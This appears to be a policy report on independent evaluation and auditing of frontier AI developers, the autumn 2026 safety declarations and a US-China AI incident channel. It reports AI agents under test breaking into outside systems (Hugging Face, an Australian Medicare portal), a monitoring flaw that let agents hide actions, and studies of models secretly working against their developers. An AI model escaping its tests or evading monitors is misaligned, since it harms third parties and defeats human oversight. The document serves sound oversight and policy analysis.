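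In its February 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating AI research. Part of its evidence was a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey did not support the conclusion. METR says that its reviewers, unlike the public, had five passages missing from the published report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the text.

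### Testing by outsiders

Outside evaluators can try things a developer did not think of or did not want to try. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of several areas, including cyberattack skills, laboratory planning and deception. OpenAI says the teams apply their own methods.

The EU code requires outside evaluation before release unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. A shortage of evaluators could therefore make the requirement optional. Another weakness, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), is that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They report that evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, which makes a reassuring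 result less reliable.

An evaluation can also be sound but cover the wrong model. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. Testing only products awaiting release would not have covered the research model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack two weeks later.

METR had tried to close this gap earlier in the year. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The report states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Such a statement requires little of a company and shows readers how far to trust the published version.

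### Auditing the whole company

An audit checks whether a company's claims about itself are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme so far. Auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would look at computers, security and decision-making as well as models, because a system can do harm without reaching a customer.

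The scheme has four AI Assurance Levels. Like the levels of the Common Criteria, they describe how thorough the checking was, not how safe the system is. Level 1 matches the best current practice. It mainly supports conclusions about a particular system, and auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2, in the near term, for the leading developers.

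Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything important. A treaty between rivals would ideally have that level of assurance, since each government would suspect the other's companies of hiding something. For now, negotiators would have to accept audits in which a determined company could deceive the auditor.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would carry out or sell such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They have a stake in the idea, but they also have more experience than most people of what companies refuse to show.

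California's SB 53 does not require frontier developers to undergo audits. Large developers must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they do not have to use any. The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on the law, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes its logic as "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check what they say.

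A year after the law passed, California still had to organise much of the checking. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues set out several basic design choices for the state: which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. They also conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. So far, documents have accumulated under the law faster than the number of people able to verify them has grown. A treaty that relied on national regulators would probably meet the same problem in most of its member states.

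An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The delay gives auditors time to recruit and train. But a developer can train several models in the year between audits. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

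Brundage and colleagues would time reviews according to what the auditor is checking. A periodic audit suits things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release. A new model or a serious incident should trigger an extra review, and software should continuously monitor changes in how a system behaves. The auditor would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. An Illinois audit could work this way if the auditor specified which model versions the report covered.

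### Examiners at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessors. It compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees can talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged matters and the architecture of its models.

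METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators in a middle tier can also publish without approval but see less than METR does, while those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval.

Anthropic concedes that the banking parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. One large difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and has no regulator to back it if the company withdraws a document or ends the arrangement.

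### METR's November findings

METR had already spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, on a separate study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It saw scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, and interviewed staff. In its report of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI use, again with wide uncertainty.

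Access to internal data let METR find evidence and also discount some of it. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because employees had answered with little thought, and because one person working faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

On the same day, METR published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR had read both a private version and the public one, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

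In August, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This does not directly contradict METR's later estimate, because Anthropic was comparing research with and without AI, while METR was comparing recent progress with earlier progress, using data that ran into October. The finding of understatement depends instead on non-public evidence that METR saw.

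Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what had sped up Anthropic's AI development would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

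The argument for secrecy is a reasonable case against publication, but it does not explain why governments should not see the evidence. A regulator with the unredacted report could check METR's reasoning without helping a competitor.

According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The filing came after METR's report, which does not prove that the report caused it, but investors and officials could by then compare the company's statement with an outside estimate.

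### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked these agreements to September's White House accord, under which it agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls.

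The terms vary a good deal between assessors, and OpenAI's are generally stricter than those Anthropic gave METR's resident team. The table also includes an earlier trial in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI for three weeks.

| Examiners | Scope | What the company can keep out of print | What the examiners can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's resident team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow categories defined in advance | Assessments without prior approval, and comments on redactions |
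| METR's acceleration study at Anthropic, August to October | How far AI is speeding up research | Any non-public information | Overall conclusions, and whether redactions affected them |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | The system that monitors internal agents | Sensitive information | A broad summary, with no independent right to disclose redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports, including limits on the work |
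| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Results on released models, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI, first phase | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Confidential information | An independent report |
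| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Confidential information | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the company can ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay can give engineers time to fix a weakness, as an embargo does for a software flaw. But a delay with no maximum length can also keep a finding from the public until the model is on sale. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says OpenAI receives the report before release but doesn't say how many days before.

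The restriction on internal models is more serious, given what happened at Hugging Face. Transluce will examine at least one such model but cannot publish what it finds. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members could act on them, though no foreign government could.

Apollo can use what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Boise State Public Radio reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees outside an approved list cannot have a substantive conversation with Apollo unless OpenAI knows about it, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.

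OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo was not satisfied, and its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Transluce says its access is not employee-like. None of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what another government would most want to know.

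Outside examiners can find faults that a company missed, even with restricted access. In the summer trial, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had repaired every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

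### Who pays and who is qualified

Unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat, the outside evaluators of the leading AI companies have mostly avoided direct payment from the firms they examine. METR is funded by donations and takes no fee for assessments. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that it accepts free use of the companies' models. Transluce is also unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

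An evaluator that refuses a fee is still not fully independent, because it needs the company to give it access. An organisation whose reputation rests on privileged access may hesitate to publish something that would end that access. OpenAI also reviews and approves the individual Transluce staff who take part. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an examination is not truly independent if the company decides much of what the examiners investigate.

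Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. A levy on developers, with a public body assigning the auditors, would resemble the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. It would address access as well as money if the law required companies to admit the assigned auditors.

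Waiting periods and other strict limits on changing jobs would leave governments and auditors with even fewer people to hire in an already small field. Since working on the Carnegie report, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic, and another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. An adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not evidence of bias in the report.

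The small number of outside examiners is also a problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its paperwork. His firm sells security services, but the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports him. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers who carried it out had six days on site and so much material that they delegated heavily to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than that of human researchers.

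Accreditation could help buyers and governments recognise a competent auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest certificates for different specialities and a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. Neither measure would quickly produce more experts. Until there are enough, an agreement would do better to require deep examination of a few companies than a shallow audit of every developer.

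### Trade secrets and routine audits

Companies worry that an evaluator who has worked inside one developer might pass its methods to a rival. Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture partly for this reason, and METR keeps the resident team's work from colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. METR also classifies information into six levels of confidentiality, checks the backgrounds of new staff and practises with them how to deflect awkward questions (METR, 2026).

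Giving outside evaluators access to developers' secrets creates a security risk, because attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to publicly available models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that held secrets from several developers would be a more attractive target, so an agreement that gives auditors access should also set security standards for them.

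Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and testing laboratories under controlled terms. For AI, a few auditors could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions. This would protect the secrets, but other governments would have to trust auditors they may not have chosen. Including an examiner acceptable to each side would reduce that problem, but the company or its government may regard that examiner as a spy.

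Audits can also become a routine in which both sides know the questions in advance. DigiNotar passed its audits despite basic faults, and a developer could prepare perfect records of tests that no longer reveal anything. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and want auditors to choose their own measures and change the scope when they find something unexpected. A treaty can protect that freedom by guaranteeing auditors the right to see records, question staff without a manager present and report obstruction, while leaving the choice of questions open.

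## The autumn 2026 declarations and the US-China incident channel

The outside examiners at Anthropic and OpenAI work by invitation, and no foreign government has a right to see their findings. Between September and November 2026, governments and companies issued a series of statements on testing, audits and incident reports that might have changed this. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

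### Who signed what

The first statement, published on 21 September, came from 21 leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The text and names are in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which probably explains why some reports counted 21 countries. The United States, China, the UK, France and Japan were not on the list, though their leaders could still join.

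Eight days later, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

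President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The version on Government.nl lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

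Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. Google, Meta and xAI accepted only the Accord, and no Chinese developer signed either text. Australia, whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent had entered in June, joined the September call but did not sign in Paris.

### What the texts promise

The verbs show how much each text asks of its signatories.

| | Call for Control, 21 September | White House Accord, 29 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
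|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Leaders "call for" companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory tests before deployment | Companies are to "implement" controls that monitor models during training and deployment | Signatories "are committed to establishing" a common framework for evaluation |
| Assurance evidence | Independent evaluators should have "sufficient access" | Companies are to "partner with" an outside auditor or evaluator, who reports to a committee of the board | Signatories "agree to publish" non-sensitive findings in a standard format; developers "commit to disclose" known risks |
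| Incident reporting | Governments should "strengthen" transparency, including shared reporting of serious incidents | The four layers of control include no report to a government | Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents |
| Power to stop a model | UN members should "explore creating" a body that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds | Companies are to ensure that someone fixes any problems found | Developers "commit to implement" ways to shut down models within their control |
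| Deadlines | None | None | None |
| Consequences | None | None, though it "may make sense to codify" the steps in law | None, though policymakers "recognize the need" for clear liability rules |

The September call mostly asks others to act. Its first point concerns what companies should do, but no company signed it. The call uses the word "mandatory", but the leaders did not commit to passing laws that would require testing in their own countries. Their most ambitious idea is an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, but they asked UN members only to explore it. They also left the capability thresholds for others to define.

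The one-page White House Accord is more concrete about how a company should organise itself. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers. The first is a set of controls that monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a committee of independent board members oversees the whole arrangement.

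In the first layer, companies are to "ensure" that their models do not hack into or access technical systems in unintended ways. This wording is unusually strong because it promises a result, and the summer's break-ins would have breached it. But the findings go to the company's own board, so the public might never learn of a breach. The Accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose an examiner and agree the terms, as OpenAI did with its four assessors.

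Trump called the document "almost like a constitution", while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a starting point for industry standards. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write those standards, but nobody outside the companies is responsible for checking that they do. Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, resigned as its head in November. The promises cover Nvidia as well as Huang, so the company should still keep them, but it is unclear who would ask his successor about them.

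The Paris Call is broader, and some of its clauses are firmer than others. The shutdown promise applies during training and internal use as well as after release. This matters because the agents that caused the summer's incidents were all under test. But the clause does not specify when a developer must shut a model down, or who else could order it to. The words "within their control" also exclude models whose weights the developer has already published.

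Another clause commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, so it requires nothing in a country without such standards. In a firmer promise, policymakers "commit to offer" confidential channels through which employees can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. A parliament could quickly check whether its government had opened such a channel.

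The Paris Call covers a broad range of incidents: serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI, and "material precursor signals of serious harm", which would include many near misses that California's law leaves out. But its obligations are weak. The signatories only recognise the value of sharing such information and of "exploring whether" a cooperation mechanism would help, even though a few paragraphs earlier they describe the need for results on incident reporting as urgent.

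If an OpenAI agent broke into another Australian government portal tomorrow, Australia would still have to rely on the company's goodwill for information about it. Australia has called for shared reporting of serious incidents, but OpenAI and the United States have not agreed. The Accord would require OpenAI to fix the fault and inform its board committee. In Paris, OpenAI recognised the value of sharing information with governments but did not promise to send any.

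### The UN's one-year target

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. This was the first general deadline in the autumn's diplomacy, but it was for governments, and developers would have no new duties until governments agreed on a framework.

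A Secretary-General can convene governments and embarrass them, but cannot make them sign a framework. The United States may be the hardest to persuade. VOA reported that Trump declared US opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence, although he added that the technology needed careful watching. A framework without the United States would bind few of the leading developers. To win US acceptance, a framework might have to leave regulation to each country and focus on narrower duties, such as warning a foreign government when an AI agent has entered its systems.

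### What Washington and Beijing announced

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a narrow arrangement of this kind when Xi visited Washington in September. After their meeting in May, Beijing had announced an AI dialogue without giving a date. Washington had issued no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared. This time both governments published their versions of the text, the White House late on 25 September and the Chinese foreign ministry the next day.

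| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agree to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

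The American wording comes from the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Both cover the channel in one sentence, which in the Chinese text appears between a paragraph on drug enforcement and one on two giant pandas going to Atlanta.

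Most of the differences are small, but the difference in terms could cause trouble. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using "AI". On 29 September, Trump ordered his government to propose a federal definition of super intelligence within 60 days. If that definition covers only the most capable systems, an American official might decide that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent was not an "SI incident", while a Chinese official would expect a call about it.

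The Chinese ministry also announced that the two countries' armed forces would conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If an AI agent disrupted a military network, officials would need to know which of the two channels to use.

Trump made clear that he did not want the arrangement to grow into technical cooperation. He told reporters that the United States was leading by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. An incident channel can work within that limit, because reporting that an agent has entered a foreign server does not require a government to explain how the developer trained the agent.

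### What hotlines are for

A hotline lets two governments exchange messages quickly when each may have to decide within hours whether the other is attacking. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took so long to arrive that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had one read out on the radio. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages are harder to misunderstand and give the recipient time to think.

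During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and American aircraft flew towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have taken them for the start of an American intervention.

An AI channel could serve the same purpose. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called it "a step in the right direction". He asked what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

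In 1967 Johnson knew where his own aircraft were, but the US government may know nothing about an agent that a private company is testing. In the Hugging Face case, even the developer took a week to realise that the agents were its own. An AI hotline would therefore have to carry questions as well as explanations. The first message might well come from the victim, asking whether the intruder belongs to anyone in the other country.

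### The missing details

Neither government has defined "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was also unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other.

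A vague trigger could make the channel useless by prompting too many reports or too few. Criminals and spies in both countries already use AI in cyberattacks, so a rule covering every attack that involved AI would overwhelm the people on duty. If the trigger were "catastrophe", neither side would use the channel until it was too late to help. The wording also has to deal with espionage. Neither government will report its own spies' operations, so both would expect to break a duty to report "any intrusion by an AI agent". They could more honestly accept a duty limited to unintended intrusions, but each would have to trust the other's account of what it intended.

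Wu also asked who should staff each end of the channel. Like the UN's directory of cyber contacts, the channel would need both a diplomat who can speak for the government and an engineer who can read a model's logs. A correct notice can still fail if it doesn't reach the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice hadn't reached the operators. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal similarly failed to reach the right people.

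The route from company to government may be the least developed part of the channel. Without a federal duty to report AI incidents, the American official who receives messages on the channel might first hear of an incident from Beijing. China's four-hour reporting rule for network operators would help if a Chinese victim had noticed the intruder, but it might not if a Chinese developer's agent had entered an American system without the developer's knowledge. Even a hotline that delivers messages in seconds would have been of little use during the weeks before OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in.

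The governments also have not explained what should follow an alert. An agreement could require the recipient to acknowledge the alert within an hour, ask its developers to search their logs, and reply by an agreed time even if it had found nothing. The sender would want an assurance that the recipient would not exploit the weakness the agent had used. Without such terms, a government could reply that it was looking into the alert and say nothing more.

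### Showing that an intrusion was an accident

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into the computers of a Chinese electricity supplier. Engineers in China see someone copying passwords and running commands. A military unit preparing to cut off the power would leave much the same traces. The American government learns that the intrusion came from a company's test and wants to convince Beijing of this.

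A prompt report is the easiest evidence for Washington to provide. If Washington reports the intrusion before the supplier notices it, Beijing has some reason to believe the account, since a spy would normally keep quiet. The message should include the times of the intrusion, the internet addresses the agent used and the accounts it entered. Chinese engineers can compare these with their own records, shut out the agent and check whether the activity stopped when Washington said it did.

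A fuller account would list every system the agent reached and explain how it got in. A liar would have reason to withhold these details, because an attacker who reveals a way in will probably lose it. Even a fuller account would not be conclusive, because an intelligence service might give up one route to protect a better one. Chinese investigators would certainly look for a second route.

The developer's records could help show intent. They contain the task that staff gave the agent, the commands it ran and often its written reasoning. If the task was to solve a puzzle on a practice server, and the logs show that the agent moved from there to the electricity supplier, an accident becomes more plausible. Evidence that the same agent also broke into American companies would strengthen the case for an accident, since a military operation would have little reason to attack them.

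Beijing would suspect that someone had edited the logs. A developer can partly address this suspicion by calculating a digital fingerprint of each day's logs and depositing it with an outside body. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. After an incident, investigators can check whether the logs still match the fingerprint from that day. A match would rule out later editing, but the logs could still have been false from the start or have left out an operation.

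Anyone reading the full logs might also learn how capable an unreleased model is, or how to repeat the attack. The two governments could agree in advance on a small group of specialists from both countries who would read the sensitive parts and report only whether the records supported the explanation. Such a group is hard to imagine for now because Trump is reluctant to share technology. Exchanging times, addresses and a list of affected systems would require much less trust.

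In the first hours after an incident, this evidence only needs to persuade the other government to investigate before it retaliates, even though it could not prove beyond doubt that the incident was an accident.

### What Shenzhen settled

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Earlier that month, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The leaders talked for about an hour, with trade, Iran and Taiwan also on the agenda.

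*Xi meets Trump* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It does not mention the incident channel or an exchange of testing practices. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Xinhua gave no date for the plan, which could include the channel.

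Trump said afterwards that it was good to have at least minimal safety measures. When asked what these might be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The two leaders also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, who said all three broadly agreed on paying attention to some uses of AI in order to prevent security threats.

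The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. In November 2024, by contrast, a White House statement recorded President Biden and Xi affirming that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more kinds of military action, but outsiders have only one official's summary of it. It also leaves "involved" undefined, so the word could cover an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds.

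Two months after announcing the incident channel, the governments had not published a definition, a contact point or an opening date. They may have settled some of these privately, since governments often keep the working details of crisis lines secret.

### Can a thin start grow?

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents, but that such a statement "will never work" without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before".

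The record of earlier pledges supports his point about follow-up more than his claim that nothing works. Most Seoul signatories published a safety framework, which had a deadline, while the undated promises led to late reports and disputes over wording. The Paris Call has no dates, so its critics have good reason to expect less from it.

Defenders of these arrangements see them as a base to build on. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the White House Accord "in many ways a positive step" but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. On the US-China channel, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Officials who have already met to discuss minor incidents would know whom to call about a serious one, and might be quicker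 to believe what they heard.

The Moscow hotline is the best precedent for starting a channel with few obligations. The 1963 agreement did not oblige either government to send any messages. In 1971 the two sides added a duty to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. In 1987 they agreed to set up permanent centres in both capitals to exchange notices about missiles and, later, other weapons.

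The hotline imposed few duties, but its designers specified the cable route, the backup radio link and the equipment at each end, and operators sent test messages every hour. The US-China AI channel has a stated purpose, but no comparable specifications or tests have been made public. Other crisis lines between the two countries have gone unanswered when needed. For example, in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

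Political goodwill is also a weak basis for the channel. Relations were unusually warm in late 2026, yet the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan, quoted by The Straits Times before that meeting, thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve AI talks, though Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If that lead narrowed, Trump might have less room to approve talks. Officials therefore have a reason to settle the channel's routine details soon, so that staff can keep testing it even when their leaders are not talking.

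### The next dates

Several meetings give governments a chance to fill in the gaps:

- **December 2026:** Trump and Xi expect to meet at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could name the contact points for the channel there.
- **15 December 2026:** The UN holds a plenary meeting, an early opportunity for member states to respond to Guterres's call.
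- **10 January 2027:** The US-China trade truce expires unless the two governments extend it again. A new trade dispute could stall the AI talks.
- **2027:** The UK holds the G20 presidency. It signed the Paris Call and coordinates the institutes' network, and it could bring incident reporting before a group that includes the United States, China and India.
- **May 2027:** The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states, meets about halfway through the year that Guterres set.
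- **23 November 2027:** That year ends.

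## What practitioners propose an agreement should require

People who test, secure and regulate AI systems have worked out some of the details missing from the autumn's declarations. Most of their proposals date from the second half of 2026, and they focus closely on the period before release, when a model runs only on its developer's computers. The Seoul pledge made risk assessment optional at that stage.

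### Keeping agents inside their tests

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter about AI models with advanced cyberattack skills. They want an international body to set industry-wide containment standards and keep a registry, eventually public, of significant security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Frontier models would at first be "air-gapped", running on computers with no connection to outside networks. The scientists argue that voluntary commitments are not enough, and that developers and testers should adopt strict containment now, while governments work on formal oversight.

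Yann LeCun, who blames the summer's break-ins on engineering failures, did not sign the letter. But a containment standard is a remedy for such failures, so his diagnosis is not an argument against this part of the letter. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, thinks the AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI. That is doubtful for research models that never reach the EU market, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

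Three days after the letter, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test AI agents. The agencies were NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the main steps. Organisations should:

- give each agent only the data, tools and systems that its task requires
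- block every network address except those on a short approved list, and send permitted traffic through a monitored gateway
- place digital tripwires outside the permitted area to reveal an agent that has got out
- decide beforehand when to shut agents down, including when the monitoring itself fails
- preserve the model and the test environment for investigators
- check every safeguard before restarting

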